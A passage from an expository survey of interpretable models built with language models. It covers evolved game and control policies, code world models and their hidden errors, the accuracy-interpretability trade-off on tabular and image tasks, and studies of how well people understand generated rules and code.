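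Google has since used AlphaEvolve for other parts of its infrastructure. According to Google DeepMind's follow-up announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system improved the rules that the Spanner database uses to reorganize stored data, which cut the extra data written by 20%.

The scheduling code shows what the rule does but not why these four terms, with equal weights, suit Google's workloads. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines this problem in three rules that FunSearch and a similar system, EoH, evolved for packing items into bins. For two of the three, it concludes that someone who read the code could not have predicted that the rule would beat best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. One rule's behavior changed at a threshold of 21, but the number 21 appears nowhere in its code.

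Mathematicians have had the same experience. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes a project in which AlphaEvolve overnight found a program that did much better than anything the team had found before, and the team didn't understand why. Not understanding a program matters more to mathematicians, who want an explanation, than to Google, which can measure how much computing power the program saves.

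### Code that vetoes moves and code that chooses them

The code that stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from making illegal moves came from a similar search. Lou and colleagues had the model write two functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. Software then ran the code in ten copies of a game until the code made an illegal move or crashed, and sent up to five of the failures back to the model. The model revised both functions if the checker had approved an illegal move, but only the proposing function if the checker had correctly rejected the move.

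The search kept many versions of the code and used Thompson sampling to pick the next one to revise. This method chooses partly at random, favoring versions with a high share of legal moves but also trying ones that have had little testing. The researchers removed lists of available moves from the games' text so that the code couldn't copy them.

On the 32 games studied most closely, the search took an average of 14.5 rounds, though chess took 64. The finished code let no illegal moves through in any of the 145 games. That score doesn't include legal moves that the code wrongly blocked, so a chess checker that never allowed castling could also score 100%.

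When the code is used to check moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses a move, the code tests whether it is legal, and the model tries again if it isn't. Across 16 two-player games, this combination won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

When the model wrote the whole policy instead, each attempt scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the reward at the end of the game, from 0 to 1. A program that played legally but always lost therefore still scored higher than one that made an illegal move. This search took 89 rounds on average.

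| Player | Average reward on 16 one-player games |
|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker | 0.745 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |

The code's lead over GPT-5.2 High is small. GPT-5.2 High did better on five games, the code did better on three, and they tied on eight. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 High only five times per game to save money. The code also came from dozens of rounds of feedback on each game, whereas the language models played without practice. The code's clearest advantage is that it cost almost nothing to run, while running the two versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

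Lou and colleagues didn't try this on two-player games. A good player has to anticipate the opponent, which often requires searching through possible replies during the game. To do that search, the code would need a simulator.

### Controllers for movement

In continuous control, the program outputs a quantity, such as a motor's torque, many times per second. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used a FunSearch-style loop to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. A run generated about 10,000 programs with an open model of 15 billion parameters. The best controller, in outline, was:

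```
x     = the angle whose sine is -obs[1] and whose cosine is obs[0]
speed = obs[2]
near upright (x between -0.5 and 0.5):  torque = 5x - 0.9 speed
anywhere else:                          torque = full power, same direction as speed
```

The first two observations give the pendulum's angle, and the third is its speed of rotation. When the pendulum is far from upright, the motor pushes as hard as it can in the direction of movement, like someone pushing a child on a swing. Within 0.5 radians of upright (about 29 degrees), the motor makes a correction that depends on the angle and speed.

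Even a controller this short takes some care to read, because the minus sign in the first line is easy to overlook. Bosio and Mueller restate the correction as 5θ − 0.9θ̇, where θ is the angle from upright and θ̇ is its rate of change. According to their equation of motion, that formula would push the pendulum away from upright. The code works because x is the angle with its sign reversed.

Bosio and Mueller also had to design their reward by trial and error, and a common result was a pendulum that kept spinning.

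It is also hard to tell from a single score what went wrong. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the language model pictures of each policy's behavior along with its score. They compared this method with the same kind of search without pictures, and with PPO, a standard way to train a neural network by reinforcement learning. In Lunar Lander, a score above 1 means the policy landed the spacecraft every time, and in Car Racing, a score of 100 is a perfect drive.

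| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, new | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Evolved code, no pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Evolved code with pictures | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

The code written with pictures did about as well as PPO. All the trained policies did worse in new situations, which is not surprising because they were trained on only five landings and four tracks. PPO had the same number of attempts as the evolved code, at most 10,000, and might have improved with more.

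*Code to Control* (2026) makes a similar comparison on Atari games. Its written policies beat PPO on all six games, but PPO trained for only 100,000 steps, and 200 million frames is standard for these games. The comparison with other methods that use language models is more informative. In Pong, the written policy scored +18, while the other three scored between −17 and −19. For continuous control, the language model writes the structure of the policy and a numerical optimizer sets the constants, as in LLM-SR.

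An evolved policy can also work outside a simulator, as *MEMENTO* (2026) showed on a physical robot arm. The system first evolves the program that scores the policies, and it could not solve either of its two test environments without this step. The scoring program therefore needs inspection too, since a readable policy can still be optimized for the wrong goal.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code writes, tests and revises a policy without human help. The researchers hide their own evaluation results from the agent so that it can't tune the policy to them. The finished policy is a program that runs without a language model. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) evolves a program that writes a new policy for each goal, and tests that program on longer task sequences than any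 in training.

### Readable rules that choose among neural skills

Some movements are hard to describe in code even when the strategy behind them is simple. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, therefore use neural networks for the skills and a few rules to choose among them. Their system is called NEXUS. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine has to rescue divers, fight enemies and surface before it runs out of oxygen. The top-level policy is:

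```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board:  surface
otherwise, if an enemy is close:              fight
otherwise, if a diver is available:           rescue
otherwise:                                    fight
```

A language model drafted these rules and a reward for each skill, working from the game's manual. A separate network then learned each skill from its reward. People still had to check the drafts and adjust details such as thresholds. The system also received object positions directly instead of finding them in the image.

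NEXUS used four rules for Seaquest and checked three conditions per decision. An earlier system, which used rules to choose every individual action, needed 16 rules and checked about 24 conditions per decision. But these counts leave out the networks that choose NEXUS's individual actions. A reader can tell from the rules that the submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is low, but not why it turned left on the way up and hit a shark.

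The rules also improved the agent's behavior. In Seaquest, agents with ordinary networks mostly shot enemies, which earns points, while the NEXUS agents rescued more divers and scored higher overall. When Emunds and colleagues removed the enemies, the ordinary agents still did badly at rescuing divers, even though the game was easier. The agents with rules improved, because the rules for nearby enemies no longer applied. In the game Kangaroo, removing the threats made the agent with fixed rules somewhat worse.

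Another version lets several rules apply at once and has a network choose among the skills they allow. This is more flexible, but the rules then explain only which skills were available.

### Simulators written as code

A language model can simulate an environment itself, by predicting the result of each action, or it can write a program to simulate it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys both approaches. Programs are easier to reproduce and enforce rules more reliably, but they only suit environments with precise rules. The survey's map of the field includes programs that simulate physical, digital and abstract environments, but none that simulate social ones, such as conversations.

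Board and card games do have precise rules. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested the approach on ten games, four of which they invented or altered so that the language model couldn't have seen them before. For each game, the method works as follows:

1. An agent plays five games with random moves and records them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the written rules and the recordings. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the next position and the rewards, and determine what each player can see and when the game ends.
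3. Software turns each recorded move into unit tests, which check whether the code gives the same results as the real game.
4. The model repairs the code using the error messages from failed tests. As with the move checkers, a tree search decides which version to repair next, for up to 500 attempts.
5. During play, a planner runs 1,000 simulations in the finished code before each move.

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more simulations on moves that have done well so far. To estimate the value of a new position, it either plays ten random games from there to the end or uses a scoring function that the language model wrote.

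Card games are harder because the planner can't see the opponent's hand. The language model therefore also writes an inference function, which makes up a history of hidden cards and moves that fits what the player has seen. Tests replay this history and check that it produces the same observations. A history that passes is possible but may be unlikely. For example, an opponent who raises in poker probably has good cards, but a function that ignored this could still pass the tests.

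For the five games without hidden information, the model needed between 2 and 17 calls on average to write a simulator. Four of the simulators were right on all 10,000 test moves, and the one for backgammon was right on 99.93%. The agent then played against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent did at least as well in nine of the ten games. These are the results for the games that end in a win, loss or draw, out of 200 matches each:

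| Game | Won | Lost | Drawn | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Chess variant | 200 | 0 | 0 | 189 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe | 182 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 195 | 0 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | 166 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| Hand of war (hidden information) | 68 | 118 | 14 | 16 |

A player who failed to make a legal move in time forfeited the game, and neither player received a list of legal moves. The backgammon and chess results therefore mainly show that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't follow the rules, and a newer model might do much better. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that planning with a simulator produces stronger play. In Hand of war, the exception among the ten games, 50 of the agent's 118 losses were forfeits.

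The method failed on gin rummy, where scoring a hand takes several steps that depend on one another. After 500 attempts, the simulator was still wrong on more than a fifth of the test moves. The agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by a wide margin, but only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. Against a planner that used the game's true code, the agent forfeited 94% of the time. It also lost slightly on average to a player that chose moves at random.

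Writing a simulator can also be more work than a game requires. Lou and colleagues point out that some complicated games have a fairly simple good strategy, so it is easier to write the policy directly.

### Accurate simulators that lose

Lehrach and colleagues say their agent played about as well as the planner with the true code in the games without hidden information. But in their detailed results, the agent lost 185 of 200 backgammon games to that planner. The simulator was 99.93% accurate, and the results don't show why the agent still lost so often.

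One possible reason is that the rare errors affect the moves that decide games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) demonstrates this with a small chess-like game from the earlier study, adding a rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 moves. The rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent planners.

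A planner that used a simulator without this rule scored 40.4% against one with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the score was 49.5%. The faulty simulator was still right about at least 98% of the positions its planner considered.

Aguilar Martín then had GPT-5.4 mini write 20 simulators from a description that left out the new rule. For ten of them, the recorded random games included one that the rule had decided, and these simulators never passed their tests. For the other ten, the rule had no visible effect in the recorded games. Nine of those simulators passed every test, but planners that used them scored only 34.5%. When the description included the rule, all 20 simulators passed, and planners that used them scored 47.1%.

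The expected harm from a rule that the tests miss is

harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

where cost is how much the missing rule lowers the agent's score, r is the share of random games that the rule decides, and N is the number of recorded games. If r is 0.025, then 40 recorded games miss the rule 36% of the time, and 200 games miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the rule decides one random game in 10,000, even 2,000 recordings miss it 82% of the time.

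More recordings can expose a faulty simulator, but they didn't help the language model repair it. Aguilar Martín tried several ways of choosing examples that showed the missing rule, but the GPT-5.4 models never inferred the rule from them. The models did turn written rules into code, so completing the written description worked. *Mind-Studio* (2026) relies more on examples. It fills the prompt with rare events, such as collisions and new objects appearing, because most recorded moves only repeat common behavior. Aguilar Martín's result is a reason for caution about this approach, although it comes mostly from one rule and one family of models.

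Aguilar Martín also had to try six other rules before constructing one that caused this problem. Among those six, the rules that mattered in competent play also came up often in random play. In small games with complete descriptions, every simulator that passed its tests was always or almost always right about the positions that planners reached. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner.

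Testing on competent play is an easy way to catch such errors. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed, a faulty inference function passed all 8,156 checks from random games, but the agent using it then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner revealed four errors, enough to reject the function. That planner needed the true rules of the game, which exist for board games but not for a factory or a hospital. In those settings, recordings of skilled people at work might serve the same purpose.

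### Clear code with a large search behind it

A code world model can be easy to read, and Monte Carlo tree search is a short program, but understanding both doesn't let a person predict which move the agent will make. In the setup of Lehrach and colleagues, a single move can depend on 1,000 simulations and up to 10,000 random games. The system is decomposable in Lipton's terms, because each part has a clear meaning, but it isn't simulatable, because nobody could work through the calculation by hand.

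Engineers can still read which moves such a planner can evaluate and what counts as winning. They can also save the search tree to see, for example, that the chosen move won 61% of its simulated games and the runner-up 58%, and they can replay any of those games. But they often can't get a short reason for the difference, such as "this move protects the bishop". Because the games are random, running the search again can also lead to a different choice unless the engineers saved the random seed.

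The search also makes simulator errors more serious, because a planner selects whatever scores highly. If a simulator of a warehouse robot leaves out the battery, the planner may choose long routes that avoid traffic, and the robot will run out of power halfway. Nothing in the code refers to long routes, so a reader would have to notice that the battery is missing and work out how that would affect the planner's choices.

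A good scoring function would partly explain a move, since it defines what makes a position valuable. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write such functions, but they improved play in only two of the ten games. The researchers also tried replacing the search with a neural network trained inside the simulator. The network chooses moves much faster, but the policy is opaque again, and reading it would require an extraction method such as VIPER.

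## How much performance is lost when a transparent model replaces an opaque one?

Code written by a language model drove a simulated racing car about as well as a trained neural network did, but features written as code were far worse than a network at choosing chess moves. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, once illustrated the supposed trade-off with a graph, but Rudin points out that the graph had no scales on its axes and was not based on data.

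### Why a simple model might lose nothing

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age or number of prior offenses. Rudin says that after some data preparation, logistic regression or a short rule list often predicts about as well as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

The proposed reason is that a limited amount of data rarely singles out one best model. Let ε be a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. The models that come within ε of the lowest error form the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

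Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

If many models perform within ε of the best one and they predict differently from one another, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Rudin suspects that such large sets of models are common, because very different algorithms often score about the same on the same data. This theory is plausible but unproven, and it allows the simple model to perform up to ε worse than the best one.

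The argument should work best for outcomes that the features only partly determine. Two people with the same age and criminal record can behave differently after leaving prison, so no model predicts arrests very accurately, and many models come close to the best possible accuracy. But the pixels of a photograph almost completely determine whether it shows a cat, so a good enough model can make very few errors, and a simple model is much less likely to come close to that accuracy.

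Even if a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-line rule list for predicting arrests, looks for the list that minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the user would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules with an error of 34% scores 0.37, and a list of ten rules with an error of 30% scores 0.40, so CORELS chooses the shorter list and gives up four percentage points of accuracy. Older algorithms add and remove conditions one at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. A transparent model can therefore do badly because the search was poor, even if a better one was available.

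Rudin's rule list matches COMPAS, but that is a weak test because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of fitting it to data. A 2018 credit-scoring competition gives better evidence. The organizer, FICO, asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

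Being able to read a model can even improve accuracy. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by interpreting their results, finding problems in the data and processing it again. Benchmarks with fixed datasets don't measure this advantage.

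### Additive models against the best opaque ones

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven types of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 tuning runs in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that more interpretability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but opaque models could still be somewhat better on average. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, which proposes a more readable kind of network for tabular data, says that additive designs often predict less well than complex ones.

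*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap by testing 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine (EBM), on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053 candidates. An EBM is an additive model that learns its curves from many small trees and can also include terms for pairs of features. The scores below come from tuning each model and combining several versions of it.

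| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1201 | 14.9% |

Elo, the rating system used in chess, here scores models by which one does better on each dataset. A 400-point lead means the higher-rated model should win ten times for each loss. RealMLP leads the EBM by 277 points, so the EBM should beat it on about 17% of datasets.

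Improvability shows how large the losses are. For one dataset, it is

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error

and the table gives the average over all datasets. From these averages, RealMLP's error was roughly 9% lower than the EBM's. On yes-or-no tasks, the error is 1 minus the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.850, a 9% lower error would raise it to about 0.863. The opaque model usually wins, but often by an amount that many users wouldn't notice.

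The EBM's score also depends partly on combining several versions, which makes the resulting model harder to read. With only the best single configuration, its improvability was 15.0%. However, Erickson and colleagues added no new features to the tables, and they say that doing so could change the ranking. A missing product of two columns hurts an additive model more than a neural network, which can learn the product itself. Language models are good at writing such features.

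Opaque models have improved a lot since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results for the latest version of TabPFN, the network that predicts new rows of a table from labeled ones. On the same 51 datasets, it has an Elo of 1866, compared with 1352 for XGBoost. These ratings aren't comparable with those from 2025, because a model's Elo depends on which other models it is compared with. XGBoost's rating fell by 94 points mainly because those other models got better.

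Prior Labs lists no additive model in its main results, but both comparisons include XGBoost, which allows a rough estimate of the gap. The EBM's error was about 6% higher than XGBoost's in 2025, and TabPFN-3.5's is about 11% lower than XGBoost's. TabPFN-3.5's error is therefore around 16% lower than the EBM's. In the example above, the AUC would rise from 0.850 to about 0.874. Averages of percentages don't combine exactly, so these figures could be off by a few points, but the performance lost by choosing an additive model seems to have nearly doubled in a little over a year.

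The gap varies widely between datasets. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports AUCs for an earlier TabPFN and for logistic regression, which is simpler than an EBM. TabPFN scored higher than logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset (0.885 compared with 0.852) but lower on the newton_hema dataset (0.952 compared with 1.000). On a wine dataset, every model tested scored 1.000. An organization can't tell from an average how much performance it would lose on its own task, but it can fit both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce opaque models for important decisions to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

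TabArena holds out randomly chosen rows of each table for testing, so the test rows resemble the training rows. Predicting for a new hospital or a later year is harder. Prior Labs found that tuned conventional networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on tables that test this kind of prediction and on very large tables. Some of this gap is due to table size, because TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other models on tables of up to 100,000 rows. These tests don't include additive models, so they can't show whether transparent models lose more or less performance when conditions change.

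### Images and open-ended language

Rudin's argument depends on meaningful features, but a single pixel means almost nothing. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, replies to Rudin that the best systems in many fields are all deep networks. Following the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording, Elton says that trying to compress networks for images or human language into simple, equally accurate models is "doomed to fail", because the world is messy and any accurate model of it must be messy too. Even highly compressed networks needed at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

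That number shows how small people had managed to make a good network by 2020, which doesn't establish how small a program could be. Elton also argues that networks interpolate between training examples instead of extracting rules, so there would be no short set of rules to recover. This is too strong as a general claim, since Michaud and colleagues found a small network that adds by carrying the 1, but it may well be true of networks trained on photographs.

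One of Elton's examples suggests that the difficulty lies in recognizing the objects a rule refers to. To find the L1 vertebra in a scan, a radiologist looks for the lowest vertebra with ribs attached and takes the next one down. Elton's networks for this task were brittle, and Elton suspects that they used a cruder method, such as finding a bright object just above the kidneys. The radiologist's rule is short and works better, but a program can't apply it without recognizing vertebrae and ribs in the pixels.

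One solution is to use a network only to recognize the parts, and to make the rest of the model readable. Rudin describes networks that compare pieces of a photograph with pieces of training images, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. However, a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a reader can see which pieces matched but not why the network rated them as similar.

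The constructability proposal, a plan to have language models build AI systems in plain code that people can review, uses tiny neural networks. In its prototype, Claude described how visual features combine into objects. A large existing network divided photographs into segments, and tiny networks learned to recognize petals and the central disks of flowers. Another network combined their outputs and recognized flower heads with 85% accuracy. The full detector, which had to tell one category of flower from everything else, was right 76% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, but an ordinary small network scored 92%, so the readable detector made three times as many errors as the ordinary network.

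The sizes of these networks are uncertain. The proposal now limits each tiny network to 1,000 parameters and gives the same number for the ordinary one. An earlier version reported 79% accuracy and a limit of 1,000 neurons. A reader objected that this made the comparison strange, because a network with 1,000 neurons usually has far more than 1,000 parameters. The current text still mentions 1,000 neurons elsewhere. If the parameter counts are right, the detector did worse even though its networks had more parameters in total than the ordinary one.

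More recent work hasn't closed the gap on images. In 2025, Poesia and Sampaio used language models to write features for recognizing handwritten digits. Even a forest of 500 trees that combined these features did worse than a neural network.

The constructability proposal's answer to Elton is that a readable system doesn't have to be small. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that comes to 100 million lines, which is about the proposal's figure for Apple's macOS. The estimate is a generous upper limit, because 20 years contain only 10.5 million minutes and this person would never sleep. But the flower detector prototype had to use networks to recognize petals because nobody had written down how to do it, not because the code would have been too long.

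Transparent models lose less on simple language tasks. On one set of movie reviews, Singh and colleagues' phrase dictionary came within 5.5 percentage points of BERT. But such tasks have only a few possible answers, while a program that wrote summaries or held conversations would need to choose among countless acceptable sentences. The constructability prototype didn't deal with language. One reader suggested starting with a tiny model that writes children's stories, and checking whether a plain-code version could guarantee something about how the parents and children in its stories treat each other.

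### Compared with what?

The phrase dictionary also beat the best other readable model on those reviews by 3.5 percentage points. A paper could therefore truthfully report a gain even though users who switched from BERT to the dictionary would lose 5.5 points. Papers on generated models use three kinds of comparison, and each measures something different.

A comparison with older transparent models is useful to someone who has already decided to use a readable model, and it can also isolate what the language model contributes. When Kumar and colleagues limited both CLIPPER and the older SLIPPER to samples of 100 examples per rule, drawn from 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 22.5% and SLIPPER's was 23.4%. These figures don't measure how much accuracy either model loses compared with an opaque one.

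To measure this loss, researchers have to compare the transparent model with a properly trained opaque model that learned from the same data. The network that lost to written policies on Atari games in *Code to Control* had only a small fraction of the usual training, so that comparison probably underestimates how much performance is lost by using a transparent model.

Comparing a program with the builder model's direct answers helps someone decide whether to write a program or keep calling the language model. The program often performs better, with the benefit of labeled examples or practice that the builder model doesn't get. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged credit risk without the labeled examples that the regression on its features learned from. Direct prompting can still perform much better when the task depends on understanding language, as it did against RuleChef's rules on bank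 customers' questions.

The table gives one result for each kind of task. The game-playing code had dozens of rounds of feedback, but the model that built it had none.

| Task | Compared with | Transparent model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables (Elo) | Trained network | EBM: 1292 | RealMLP: 1569 |
| Flower photographs (accuracy) | Trained network | Tiny networks in a readable structure: 76% | Ordinary small network: 92% |
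| Car racing on new tracks (score) | Trained network | Evolved code: 96.4 | PPO: 94.5 |
| Short texts (error) | Older transparent model | CLIPPER: 14.8% | Decision tree: 21.3% |
| Bacterial growth outside the training range (error) | Older transparent method | LLM-SR: 0.03 | PySR: 1.01 |
| One-player games (average reward) | Builder model answering directly | Written policy: 0.870 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.673 |

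## Can people understand the models that language models write?

Giving up accuracy for a transparent model makes sense only if people can use the transparency. Researchers have often assumed people can, because a short rule list looks easy to follow. The largest experiments on this question used small models that weren't written by language models, but they give some idea of how much a person can take in.

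### How size affects people's use of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people rules for recommending foods or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to use the rules to work out what to recommend in a given situation, whether a particular recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one detail of the situation would change that answer.

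The rule sets had at most ten lines. Some used new concepts, which were combinations of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that appeared repeatedly. Each combination was either spelled out every time or given a name.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Concepts have names instead of being spelled out | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds |
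| Each condition appears once more | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

The ranges cover the food and medicine versions of the experiment, and the result in the last row could be due to chance. Participants took longer with more complex rules but didn't clearly make more mistakes, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told them to put accuracy before speed.

People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed detail than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Auditors often have to answer questions like these, such as whether a bank's rules would still refuse a loan if the applicant were ten years older.

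These results come from people who could already use such rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online but analyzed only 367, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions.

### Seeing a model's workings can hide its errors

A readable model should also help people notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. All versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

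In the first two experiments, people who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none.

Seeing the coefficients didn't help people decide how much to trust the model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by copying its predictions. Participants who saw the two coefficients followed the model no more closely than those who used the eight-feature version without seeing its coefficients.

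The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. At New York prices, the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than a similar one with a single bathroom. People who could see the bathroom coefficient corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't.

The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but essentially disappeared when a message warned people about the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the researchers' explanation that the coefficients distract people from the apartment itself.

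A readable model can help someone who looks for faults in advance, even if it hinders someone who uses it case by case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Their results therefore don't show that developers should hide how models work. The participants were also members of the public using one model, and experts might do better. The researchers suggest asking users for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and showing the model's workings only on request.

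### How large are the generated models?

The median CLIPPER rule set has 4.5 to 13.5 rules, depending on the version and the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues think people can easily inspect that many, and it is close to the sizes that Lage and colleagues tested. But individual runs vary a lot, and with 2,000 training examples, one version produced anywhere from 1 to 74 rules. Higher accuracy can also require more rules. With 1,200 examples, adding hints to the prompt made the rules more accurate but raised the median from 8 rules to 12.

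CLIPPER's rules also take more work to apply than the same number of rules about aliens, because a person has to check every rule and add up the weights of those that match, instead of finding the line that fits the situation. Applying CLIPPER's rules is more like using the eight-coefficient price model.

The functions that CLIPPER wrote to find values in patients' notes are longer. The median length is 81.5 lines of code per type of value, such as sodium level, so the ten types together come to roughly 800 lines.

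LeaPR models, which combine features written as code, are far larger. Poesia and Sampaio report that a single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of feature code and that its 500 decision trees can each be up to 50 questions deep. Nobody could understand such a model as a whole.

People can partly inspect a LeaPR model, because each feature is a separate function. In chess, a feature that adds up the value of the pieces takes 6 lines of code, and one that measures how close pawns are to promotion takes 51. A reader can also learn from the full list of features, because the model can use only what they measure. If a lender used a LeaPR model, an auditor could confirm that no function reads the applicant's address, although other features might correlate with it.

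Even a single prediction can involve up to 25,000 comparisons, too many to follow by hand. Poesia and Sampaio therefore use SHAP, a post hoc method whose scores summarize the forest's calculation without reproducing it. SHAP is more useful here than for a network that takes pixels as input, because a person can understand the features it ranks, but the forest still needs a post hoc explanation, much as a network does.

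### Short code can mislead too

Rules that are clear individually can be hard to understand together. CLIPPER sets each rule's weight after taking the earlier rules into account, so the weight means little by itself. In the census data, a rule for married people with at least a bachelor's degree who work at least 40 hours a week would at first have had a weight of about 0.9, a strong sign of a high income. After the loop had kept two rules, its weight would have been about −0.1, probably because the earlier rules already covered most of these people. Ten rules can match in up to 1,024 different combinations, and a reader can't tell from one rule what the total will be.

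Correlated features cause a similar problem. The eight-feature price model has a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which offsets the overlap between that feature and the number of bedrooms. Someone who read the coefficient alone might conclude that buyers dislike extra rooms. In LeaPR's detector of AI-written text, two of the three most important features measure the kinds of quotation marks used and are strongly correlated. If an engineer removed one to see whether it mattered, the detector could rely on the other, and quotation marks would seem less important than they are.

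Names and comments can also be wrong or incomplete. For the census data, CLIPPER kept a rule that applies only to people aged 30 or over, but the comment above the code mentions only education, marriage and working hours. LeaPR's bird classifier has features whose descriptions refer to vegetation, but the code measures how green or blue the middle of the picture is, so a green bird could count as vegetation. Poesia and Sampaio use these descriptions when they present SHAP's results, so errors in the descriptions make those explanations misleading.

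Some code never runs. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) includes an example function that converts Celsius to Kelvin, although its description wrongly gives the target as Fahrenheit. The function handles temperature differences in its first lines, so the code that handles them again in its last line never runs. This duplicate is harmless, but code that never runs can also look like a safeguard. If a medical program returns its advice before the line that checks for allergies, a reader who sees that line may wrongly believe that the program checks every patient.

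### How well do people review code written by AI?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, researchers and developers each wrote one short piece of Java code themselves and another with a language model's help. The experimenter then planted faults in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and gave the participants a third piece of code they had never seen. For two of the three programming tasks, this unfamiliar code came from a language model. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the code they had written with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

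A reviewer of a generated model is usually reading unfamiliar code. Each piece of unfamiliar code in this experiment contained five faults. If a reviewer has a 66.9% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others, the chance of finding all five is 13%. Real reviews may go worse, because these pieces were short and the participants knew they contained faults.

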